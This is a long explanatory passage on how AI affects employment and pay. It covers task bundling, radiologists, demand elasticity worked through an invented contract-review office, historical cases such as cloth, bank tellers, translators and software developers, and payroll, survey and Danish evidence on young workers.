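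The same task can require expertise relative to the rest of one job and be easy relative to the rest of another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a large part of an editorial assistant's skill. If a model does it, the professor's remaining work becomes more specialised, while the assistant loses some of what justified their pay. A single exposure label for "proofreading" therefore cannot show who benefits.

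*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that a model can also give workers expertise they lack. The study followed 5,172 customer support agents as they gained access to an AI assistant at different times. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became a little faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

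In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) put the gain for novices and low-skilled agents at 34%. They suggest the assistant had learned the habits of the best agents and passed them on. *Generative AI at Work* also reports that access to the assistant helped agents learn and improved their English, especially outside the United States.

As with taxi drivers, a newcomer with the assistant can do more of what used to take experience, which could eventually lower the pay of experienced agents. The productivity results do not show that pay fell, however. The agents also still handled the conversations themselves, so the study is better evidence about augmentation than about what happens after a model takes over a task.

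Within an occupation, the effect on pay also depends on what each person is good at. Freund and Mann, in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, point out that when a machine takes over one task in a job, the remaining tasks become more important. If a model takes over clause analysis, a contract reviewer who is good with clients may earn more, while a colleague valued for that analysis may earn less.

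### Radiologists, ten years after the prediction

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) quotes him in full and judges that he was not wrong about the technology.

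The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. Some spot possible tumours, measure organs or sharpen blurred images. Others move urgent scans to the front of the queue or help draft the report. Some can also suggest a diagnosis, according to *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026).

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also compare the findings with the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, explain them to other doctors and sign the report. Many also talk to patients and manage staff. These tasks depend on each other, as in the O-ring model. Correctly identifying a tumour does the patient little good if nobody notices that the same spot was there five years ago, or if nobody tells the surgeon.

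Law and liability also make the tasks hard to separate. Software cannot hold a medical licence, and most of these products are made for clinicians, so a patient cannot simply buy one in place of a radiologist's report. Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'* summarises research by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who list liability among the reasons firms cannot split up a job. A doctor who has to answer for the whole report needs to know how each part was produced.

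The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and Fortune reports salaries of up to $571,000. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites official projections that radiology employment will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The American College of Radiology calls the shortage of radiologists a crisis, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

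Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco Bay Area has a shortage of 600 imaging technicians. Technicians operate the scanners and do not interpret the images, so the shortage is stronger evidence of demand for scans than of the value of reading them.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. An ageing population needs more scans, and hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without the software. Training a radiologist also takes about a decade after college, so supply responds slowly and a shortage can keep pay high for years. An occupation with no licence, quicker training and steady demand could fare much worse after an equally good tool arrived.

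Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis and that he expects radiologists to work with AI. His forecast is more accurate when read as a claim about that one task, but his advice to stop training radiologists concerned the whole profession. If medical schools had followed it, today's shortage of radiologists would be worse.

Radiology also exposes a weakness in Autor and Thompson's assumption that nobody needs the expertise for a task once a machine does it. Wu argues that people cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. A trainee who has read few scans alone may accept whatever the software highlights. As long as radiologists have to catch the software's errors, automating the reading will not open the profession to people who cannot read a scan.

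Hospitals may nevertheless change what the job includes. Gans describes two ways they could do this if software took over more of the work of reading scans. One radiologist could both consult with other doctors and supervise the software, or the hospital could split these tasks between two specialists. Either arrangement would change which skills the hospital pays for, and a study that kept the old definition of "radiologist" would miss much of that change.

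### Questions to ask of any job

Whether a firm can split a job's tasks among several people affects how easily it can automate part of the job. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that employers pay for jobs rather than separate tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how hard a job is to split. Splitting is easy when one person can pass the work on with a short note, and hard when the next person has to reconstruct everything that went before.

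In the office of 100 contract reviewers, talking with clients takes 800 hours a week, and deciding and signing off takes 400. If specialists did each task, the office would need 20 full-time people to talk with clients and 10 to decide and sign off. But someone who signs off without having spoken to the client has to find out what the client wanted. If that takes as long as deciding and signing off, the office needs 20 people for that task instead of 10, and specialisation has to save enough to pay for the extra 10.

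In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that automation tends to split a job when the machine has a standard interface that anyone can use. It can broaden a job when operating the machine requires knowledge that only the current worker has. He also shows that keeping a senior job intact can eliminate the job of the junior worker who used to do the automated task. An assessment of what is left of a job therefore has to cover the people who support it as well as the person who holds it.

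An analyst should also find out who has to sign the work and what that person must do before signing. The law, an insurer or the client may require the signature. That requirement alone protects only the hours spent signing, which are one-tenth of the week in the contract office, but it protects far more if the signer has to follow the whole chain of clauses again. Coy, in *May Your Job Be Messy*, puts entrepreneurs and senior managers in the most protected group because their value rests on authority and trust, which a signature alone does not supply.

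Finally, one task often holds up the rest. An analyst can find it by asking what would happen if every other task took half as long. If clients of the contract office usually take a week to answer questions about what they want, faster drafting will hardly change when they get their contracts. The office would gain more from a reviewer who asks the right questions on the first call. If that conversation is what keeps people in the job, the analyst needs to track how well models can conduct it, even though their scores on drafting and clause analysis get most of the attention.

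## Estimating how much more work will be bought when it gets cheaper

When workers become more productive, a firm may need fewer or more of them. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day until they learn to make ten. The price of a calculator then falls. If customers still want only ten a day, one worker can make them all and the firm dismisses the other nine. If the lower price raises demand to 200 a day, the firm needs 20 workers.

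Economists measure how much buyers respond to a lower price by the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% price cut raises sales by about 5%. Demand is elastic if this figure is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

In *AI and Jobs* (2018), James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, shows why 1 is the dividing line. He starts from the fact that employment equals the labour needed per unit times the number of units sold.

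1. If each worker makes *A* units and customers buy *D* units at price *p*, the industry employs *L* = *D*(*p*)/*A* workers.
2. Competition pushes the price down to the labour cost of a unit, *p* = *w*/*A*, where *w* is the wage. When *A* rises by 1%, the price falls by about 1%.
3. Sales then rise by ε%, where ε is the elasticity, while the labour needed for each unit falls by 1%. Employment changes by about (ε − 1)%.

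A 1% gain in productivity raises employment by 0.5% if the elasticity of demand is 1.5, but lowers it by 0.5% if the elasticity is 0.5.

### How many contract reviewers keep their jobs

In the invented office of 100 contract reviewers, a model whose work is easy to check cuts the labour for each review to 54.5% of its old level and the cost to 58.7%. If the office passes the whole saving on to its clients, and wages stay the same, the number of jobs is

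*jobs* = 100 × 0.545 × 0.587^(−ε)

The last term is the number of reviews sold, as a multiple of the number sold before the price fell. It is a power because the elasticity applies to each successive 1% price cut, and the increases compound. The price falls by 41.3% in total, so at an elasticity of 1, clients buy 70% more reviews (1/0.587 = 1.70).

| Elasticity | Reviews sold at the full price cut (before = 100) | Jobs if clients get the whole saving | Jobs if clients get half | Jobs if the firm keeps it all |
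|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 131 | 71 | 61 | 55 |
| 1 | 170 | 93 | 69 | 55 |
| 1.5 | 222 | 121 | 77 | 55 |

If the office passes the whole saving on to clients, it needs an elasticity of about 1.14 to keep all 100 jobs. Bessen's threshold is exactly 1 because labour is the only cost in his formula, whereas the office also pays for the model. At an elasticity of 1, clients spend the same total as before, but 7% of it now goes to the model's provider, which leaves enough to pay 93 reviewers.

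If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't change, so clients have no new reason to buy more reviews. The office then needs about 55 people however elastic demand is. If the firm passes on half the saving, the break-even elasticity rises to 2.6. An analyst therefore needs to know how much competition the firm faces. Clients will probably get most of the saving if they can easily get quotes from five offices, but they may get none if they are tied to one.

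Costs that the model does not affect also limit how far the price can fall. Suppose rent, insurance and other overheads made up a third of the old price. Passing on the whole saving would then lower the price to 72% of its old level, and the break-even elasticity would be about 1.9. But Bessen points out that technology can also raise demand by improving quality, customisation or speed. An office that returns a contract the same afternoon may win work without lowering its price.

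### Finding the elasticity of a real service

For most occupations, an analyst has to estimate the elasticity from what is known about the customers. One sign of elastic demand is a large group of people who need the service but go without it. For the contract office, small businesses that sign leases unread because a review costs too much would be such a group. Bessen mentions a precedent in law, where the number of paralegals grew as firms bought more software to search documents for evidence in lawsuits. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with lawyers searching more because searching became cheaper.

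Other customers need a fixed amount of work. A chain with 200 shops has 200 leases, and it won't sign more just because reviewing them gets cheaper. A company that must have one audit a year won't buy a second at half price. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI report, lists similar limits, including emergencies, legal mandates, fixed staffing, public budgets and insurance payments.

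Demand also depends on who pays, since a patient whose insurer covers a scan hardly notices its price. With public services, it depends on how the budget is set. A court that always spends a fixed sum on interpreting buys twice as many hours when the price halves, which is an elasticity of 1, but one that needs an interpreter for a fixed number of hearings buys no more.

Most services have both kinds of customer. Suppose 70 of every 100 reviews go to large companies with an elasticity of 0.3 and 30 go to small businesses with an elasticity of 2. After the full price cut, the large companies buy 17% more reviews and the small businesses buy 2.9 times as many. The total number of reviews sold rises by 69%, and the office keeps 92 jobs. The small businesses' share of reviews rises from 30% to more than half.

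The office could also measure the response directly by quoting a lower price to a randomly chosen half of new enquirers. If a 10% discount brings in 8% more reviews, the elasticity is roughly 0.8. However, some of the extra clients would otherwise have gone to a rival. One office can grow to 121 reviewers while offices elsewhere close, so a forecast for the occupation should use the whole market's response, which is usually smaller.

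### Cloth, steel and cars

Elasticity can change greatly as a market matures. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) describes how power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of factory weavers grew. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold over the century and consumption rose 100-fold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. The same industry shrank in the 20th century. American makers of cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

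Bessen explains both periods by ranking the uses of cloth by their value to the buyer. A first set of clothes is worth buying even at a high price, but curtains only once cloth is cheap. When cloth is too expensive for most uses, a price cut makes many of them affordable at once. Once people have all the clothes and curtains they want, a further cut hardly increases sales. His estimates for three American industries follow this pattern.

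| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The model accounts for at least 98% of the variation in demand per person, but two series that both trend for a century are easy to fit. Bessen also assumes that the values buyers place on different uses follow a bell-like curve (a lognormal distribution). Under this assumption, elasticity always falls as the price falls relative to income, so the data determine only how steeply it falls. The model leaves out close substitutes, and Bessen attributes part of the later job losses in textiles and steel to foreign trade.

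The mechanism is still plausible for knowledge work, and may run faster there. Cloth took more than a century to go from scarce to plentiful. If models cut the price of a legal review by 41% in two years and again soon afterwards, the market could pass through its period of job growth within a decade. Bessen limits his analysis to 10 or 20 years for this reason, and because demand no longer preserves jobs in an occupation once machines can replace its workers completely. He found that such replacement had been rare, since only elevator operators, of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, had disappeared mainly because of automation by 2010.

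### Bank tellers and the customers who stopped coming

Bank tellers are the best-known example of automation without job losses. American banks installed more than 400,000 cash machines, and between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. Because branches became cheaper to run, banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also spent more time selling financial products and dealing with small businesses.

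Bessen reports that teller jobs did not decline as the machines spread. His two urban figures imply a small fall (13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93), so new branches offset most but not all of the labour saving there. Banks were also competing for each other's customers, so the growth in branches shows how banks responded to lower costs rather than a 43% rise in the public's demand for banking.

Teller jobs declined later, falling by 15% between 2022 and 2023 alone, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* reports 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. The bureau expects more capable machines and video kiosks to reduce the number of tellers in each branch, but it also expects fewer people to visit branches because they can deposit cheques by phone. The Richmond Fed (2025), a regional arm of the American central bank, likewise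 links a jump in branch closures to mobile and online banking.

Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, whereas phones let customers bank without them. An elasticity can't be used to predict the second kind of change, because it measures how much more people buy from branches when the price falls, provided they still need a branch. The contract office faces the same risk. Its price cut may win over some people who used to sign leases unread, but they could instead give the lease to a model themselves.

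### Translators

Translators may already be in this position. A company that pastes a supplier's email into a free translation program pays no one for the translation. The total amount of translated text could therefore multiply while translators sell less, so growth in that total is not evidence that demand for translators is elastic.

The official count of American jobs for interpreters and translators fell by about 6% in two years, from about 78,300 in 2023 to 75,300 in 2024 and 73,900 in 2025. The 2025 figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. The earlier two are bureau figures reported by the trade publication Slator (2023) and the Maryland Office of the Deaf and Hard of Hearing (2024). All three come from separate editions of the bureau's handbook, so changes of method could explain some of the difference.

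The self-employed seem to account for nearly all of the fall. Their share of the total dropped from 32% in 2023 to 28% in 2025, or from about 25,100 people to about 20,700, while the number of employees hardly changed. This is consistent with clients cutting back first on freelancers, whom they can stop using without dismissing anyone, although some freelancers may have taken staff jobs instead.

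The bureau projects growth of 2% by 2035. It expects globalisation and a more diverse population to raise demand, and video calls to create work for sign language interpreters. It accepts that AI makes translators more efficient, but argues that computers can't yet match them in most cases. That judgement is open to dispute, since the human raters in *GPTs are GPTs* placed this occupation among the three most exposed as early as 2023. The forecast is also hard to test because the occupation combines two kinds of work. Sign language interpreters could gain jobs while translators of manuals lose them, leaving the total almost unchanged.

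Pay is harder to track than employment. The bureau's median of $60,170 excludes the self-employed, who would be the first affected if rates fell. Translators now often edit machine drafts, and a freelancer who is paid less per word for this may earn less for a full week's work while still counting as one job.

### Software developers

Software is the most promising case for elastic demand, because almost every organisation has programs it would like but can't afford. Developer employment has held up so far. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, found that developers made up a larger share of the United States population in 2025 than in 2021. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, found that their share of American employment rose over the past year, even though AI has changed their work more than most. The Bureau of Labor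 Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* counts 1.7 million developers in 2025 and projects that the number will grow 10% by 2035.

Software job postings have also partly recovered. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that they grew by almost 15% after Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, while all postings fell by 7%. Software postings started from a low level, though, and on May 1, 2026, they were still at 72% of their February 2020 level, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026).

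Newer figures show slower growth. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, reports that engineering openings at technology companies grew by 29% through 2024 and 15% through 2025, but by only 2.5% over the year to November 2026. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak. Since January 2024, openings have risen by 44% while hiring has fallen by 17%. Rachitsky infers that good engineers have become harder to find, but the gap may also arise because his count of openings is worldwide while his count of hires covers only the United States.

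Hiring can also fall while employment stays stable, because companies have fewer engineers to replace when fewer leave. Estimating how many people the work supports therefore requires employment figures, since hiring figures measure how easy it is to get a job in the field.

Software job postings may have risen because models made software cheaper and customers are buying much more of it. Another possible cause is heavy spending on AI, since companies doing it would want more developers even if the price of software had not changed. Indeed Hiring Lab attributes 37% of the rise between May 2025 and May 2026 to jobs with AI in the title, which fits the second explanation. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on the price of comparable software and the amount sold.

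They also differ on who benefits from the demand. Senior roles made up 71% of the same rise in postings, and Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that employment among young developers has fallen by 20%. If models do the tasks that companies used to give beginners, elastic demand for software can create jobs for experienced developers while removing the usual way for beginners to gain experience.

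### OpenAI's map of 900 occupations

Richmond's framework, which OpenAI published in April 2026, combines exposure with two other measures. The first, *human necessity*, is whether a job needs a person for legal reasons (a judge), relational reasons (a teacher) or physical reasons (a plumber). The second is the price elasticity of demand for what the occupation produces. The framework uses three questions to sort more than 900 occupations, which account for 99.7% of American employment.

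1. Can people use AI extensively in the occupation? If they can't, Richmond expects less immediate change.
2. If they can, is AI likely to reduce the number of workers needed, after allowing for extra demand? If it isn't, the job may grow.
3. If it is, could the work go on with much less human involvement? If it could, the job is at higher risk of automation in the short term. If it couldn't, the job will be reorganised and may lose some workers.

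The table gives the results, with OpenAI's records of work-related ChatGPT use and changes in unemployment between early 2024 and early 2026.

| Group | Share of jobs | Theoretical exposure | Exposure matched by ChatGPT use | Change in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | +0.3 points |
| Reorganisation, possible decline | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | +0.3 points |
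| Possible growth | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | +0.3 points |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | +0.6 points |

Richmond stresses that these shares indicate where pressure may appear first and are not a forecast of job losses. The framework improves on a plain exposure score by separating occupations that the score would group together. For example, contract reviewers are highly exposed whatever the elasticity. The occupation would fall into the growth group if its elasticity were well above 1.14. Below that, it would face reorganisation if the law required a qualified person to sign, and higher automation risk if it did not.

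The elasticities are the weak point, because nobody measured them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 estimated from a description of each occupation how much more of its output customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10% and the quality stayed the same. It rated demand for graphic designers and software developers among the most elastic and demand for firefighters among the least. Richmond considers these estimates rough but largely consistent with published research. But the model's figures for teachers lie between 0.3 and 0.45, while a study of teachers in Wisconsin found 0.72.

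Errors of that size matter most near the break-even point. If the true elasticity for the contract office were 1.3 and a model estimated 0.9, the forecast would be 88 jobs instead of 109. An estimate based on a 10% price cut may also mislead when the price falls by 40% or more. Richmond acknowledges that AI could eventually make some output so abundant that extra demand no longer offsets the labour saved.

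Records of ChatGPT use confirm that people use it more in exposed occupations, but they are a weak check on Richmond's forecasts because they hardly distinguish the jobs that demand may save from those it may not. Richmond reports that use is about three times as high in the jobs at most risk (23.8%) as in those facing less pressure, but it is almost as high in the jobs that may grow (22.7%). Unemployment doesn't distinguish them either, and it rose most in the group where Richmond expects the least change.

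OpenAI has an interest in the result, since it sells the models and would prefer the public to expect a manageable transition. Still, the framework's 18% is not comforting, because it amounts to about 27 million jobs.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Richmond also notes that the framework does not fully capture effects that spread from one occupation to another. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divide the effect of automation on the whole economy's demand for labour into three parts. The *displacement effect* is the work that machines take over from people. The *productivity effect* is the extra demand for labour that results when automation lowers costs, both in the same industry and wherever customers spend what they save. The *new-task effect* is the demand for people to do new kinds of work that technology creates.

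The contract office illustrates the first two. At an elasticity of 0.5, it employs 71 reviewers, so 29 lose their jobs. Its clients used to pay $200,000 a week and now pay about $153,000, even though they buy more reviews. If they spent the other $47,000 on services whose only cost was labour at the same wage, that would support 23 jobs elsewhere. About $11,000 a week goes to the model's provider, which pays its own staff but also buys chips and electricity.

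This offset depends on how much the technology saves, so a mediocre model can be worse for employment than an excellent one. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies "so-so" when they replace workers while barely lowering costs. If the office's model cut the labour for each review to 54.5%, but its fees were so high that the price fell by only 5%, even an elasticity of 1.5 would leave only 59 jobs, and clients would have almost nothing extra to spend.

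New tasks have often absorbed workers whom machines displaced. Bessen notes that desktop publishing reduced the number of typographers but increased the number of graphic designers, and that automated phone systems replaced switchboard operators while companies hired more receptionists. People have worried before that this process was ending. Autor, in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, quotes an earlier warning that new industries offered "comparatively few jobs for the unskilled or semiskilled". By 1964, such fears were strong enough that President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission.

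New kinds of work have created jobs in the past, but that is weaker evidence about the effects of language models than it seems. No machine could design a website when companies first needed web designers, but a general-purpose model may be able to attempt a new office task as soon as a manager can describe it. New work raises demand for people only if they do it better or more cheaply than the model.

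How long people keep a new task matters as much as how many new tasks appear. Suppose each year's new tasks occupy 1% of the workforce. If people keep each task for 20 years before machines take it over, these tasks will eventually occupy 20% of the workforce. If models take them over after three years, the figure is 3%. Workers would also have to retrain far more often, and many might reasonably decide that a two-year course isn't worth taking if the job will last only three years.

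Some new tasks should remain human work for longer because they need a person for reasons other than ability. A company may want someone to answer for what its agents did, or a client may insist on discussing a settlement with a person. Nobody has yet recorded how to do new tasks, so they also tend to depend on unwritten context, which models still handle poorly. Even if models could do every new task, limited computing power might leave some work to people. But no employer would pay them much more than a model would cost for the same work.

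Berger argues that people who expect both very rapid growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what the economy would do with all its extra capacity. Someone has to buy the additional output. But the buyers don't have to be the displaced workers, and producing the output may not take much labour. If the owners of AI companies spend their gains on more data centres, production can grow quickly while adding few office jobs.

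For now, companies are filling new AI roles with people, as the job titles in Indeed's postings show. To find out whether this will continue, an analyst could track one such role over several years, recording how many people companies hire for it and how much of its work they later give to a model.

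## Checking predictions against data on hiring, employment and pay

Analysts can check a forecast for an occupation against data on hiring, employment and pay since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. So far, American payroll records show a large and growing shortfall in employment among young workers in exposed jobs, but surveys of graduates, Danish official records and counts of whole occupations show little or no change.

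### How such a study works

Researchers make four choices:

1. They choose an exposure measure, which sorts occupations, firms or workers by how much AI could affect them.
2. They choose a comparison group that AI should affect less.
3. They choose a starting date, often the release of ChatGPT.
4. They choose an outcome, such as employment, hiring, unemployment or pay.

They then subtract one change from the other:

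*estimated effect* = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the comparison group)

Economists call this a difference in differences. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. But the result still includes anything other than AI that affected one group more than the other, so it is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before the starting date.

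Factors other than AI could also have affected exposed occupations differently from other occupations in these years. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages firms from expanding. Some employers also over-hired during the pandemic and later cut back. A review by the think tank Brookings describes research by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began before ChatGPT's release and fits the rise in interest rates better. Company statements cannot settle the question because, as Brookings points out, a chief executive looks better blaming AI for a hiring freeze than admitting to over-hiring.

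Education is another confounder. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything that hurts graduates can look like an effect of AI. Many recent graduates studied through the pandemic and may have learned less. Graduates' jobs are also easier to do from home. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a New York Fed analysis in which companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring started to decline about six months before ChatGPT, and that he suspects remote work.

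According to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*, recent graduates' employment advantage over other workers has been shrinking since the 2010s. It narrowed by 0.6 percentage points between the summer of 2021 and the release of ChatGPT, and by another percentage point in the following year. A study that looked only at the second period could attribute all of that period's decline to AI.

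### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, using the labels GPT-4 assigned in 2023.

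They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations. But workers aged 22 to 25 fared very differently depending on their occupation.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three less exposed groups | 100 | 110 |
| Two most exposed groups | 100 | 89 |

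The exposed group stands at 89, which is 19% below the 110 it would have reached if it had kept pace with its peers (89/110 = 0.81). Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasise the 19% figure, which is easy to misread as a fall in employment. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell by 11%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth elsewhere. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

In 2022, 57 of every 100 workers in this age range were in the two most exposed groups, and 43 were in other jobs. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47, so total employment had fallen by only two. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, there would be about 63 of them, 12 more than there are. Some of the young people who would have filled those 12 jobs may be unemployed, but others may be working in less exposed occupations or at firms outside the sample.

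The gap in employment between more and less exposed jobs also exaggerates the loss if young people move from the first group to the second. Suppose each group starts with 100 jobs, and then five people take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. The exposed group now has 95 jobs and the other has 105, a gap of almost 10%, although exposed jobs fell by only 5% and total employment did not change.

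The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Separations, which include resignations and dismissals, became rarer in both groups, and among young people they fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in less exposed ones. A small cut in staff can greatly reduce the hiring of beginners. Suppose ten of the contract office's 100 reviewers leave each year and the office normally replaces them with people in their early twenties. If it replaces only seven, its staff shrinks by 3% but its hiring of beginners falls by 30%. Layoff figures would not include this cut, because the office laid nobody off.

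Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those where they mostly work with its help. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10% more for each standard deviation increase in automating use. The figure was about 4% for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for older workers. In occupations with more use that complements workers, employment grew slightly faster among people in their forties. One possible reason for the age differences is that models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks and written procedures, whereas experienced workers rely more on what they have learned by practice. Higher interest rates would not obviously explain why employment changes differed by both age and type of use.

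### How much of the gap could have another cause

The researchers describe their results as descriptive facts, not estimates of AI's effect. They tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations with similar exposure to interest rates, similar scope for remote work or similar shares of graduates. The next table compares only the groups most and least exposed to AI, out of five, at firms in the data since 2018, so its first row differs slightly from the 19% above. The last column gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

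| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, although the measure of exposure to interest rates predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods production. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result, which is evidence against over-hiring in technology as the main cause. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the range then includes zero.

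It is unclear whether to adjust for education. If the pandemic harmed graduates' prospects for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller, adjusted figure is closer to the truth. But if models are replacing the knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

The size of the measured decline also depends on the starting date. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. Young workers' employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell back to roughly its earlier level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. It kept falling for more than three years after that, which the end of the pandemic boom alone would not explain. The total fall is about 30 points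 measured from mid-2020, and about 17 or 18 measured from ChatGPT's release.

ADP's clients also may not represent the country. The sample has too many large firms and manufacturers, and too few shops and restaurants. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was 13.2 points in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it could have been zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew faster in the survey data. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers explain part of this difference. The ADP result is therefore more convincing for jobs in law or accounting firms than for jobs in hospitals or town halls.

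The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure, so it has widened by four percentage points in under a year. Earlier versions of the study headlined declines of 13% and then 16%, but those estimates came from a model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they aren't comparable with the 19%. The three researchers write in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that firm-adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices, and that no single study, including theirs, is definitive.

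### Graduates, Danish employers and whole occupations

Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face the highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly source of the official American unemployment rate. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had finished a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying.

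New graduates look for work in June, July and August, when their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers, because comparing August with March would show a rise every year. They also compared young graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no spike in young graduates' unemployment and no statistically significant rise relative to either group.

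The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. Including these "sidelined unemployed" raised the rate by nearly two points, but the higher rate still showed no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu compared occupations and found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people can do the work remotely, which supports the New York Fed's explanation.

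The comparison groups matter because graduates' unemployment had already risen. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, puts it at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. An analyst who looked only at graduates might blame AI for what seems to be a weak job market for young people in general.

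These results don't contradict the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to be a market analyst but works at a hotel reception desk counts as employed, even though the analyst job is missing. The survey also reaches only about 60,000 households a month, and few of them include a recent graduate. With so small a group, a modest effect could exist without producing a statistically significant change.

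Denmark has better records for testing whether the firms that use AI are the ones that cut jobs. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks, at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, and compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not.

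Two years after ChatGPT's release, adopting chatbots had made no measurable difference to workers' earnings or recorded hours. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, and they are near zero even for people who used chatbots every day. But about 17% of chatbot users in workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks.

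Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young workers were losing ground in exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer young workers than those that didn't. This is the strongest evidence against the simplest explanation of the American gap, that firms buy chatbots and stop recruiting juniors.

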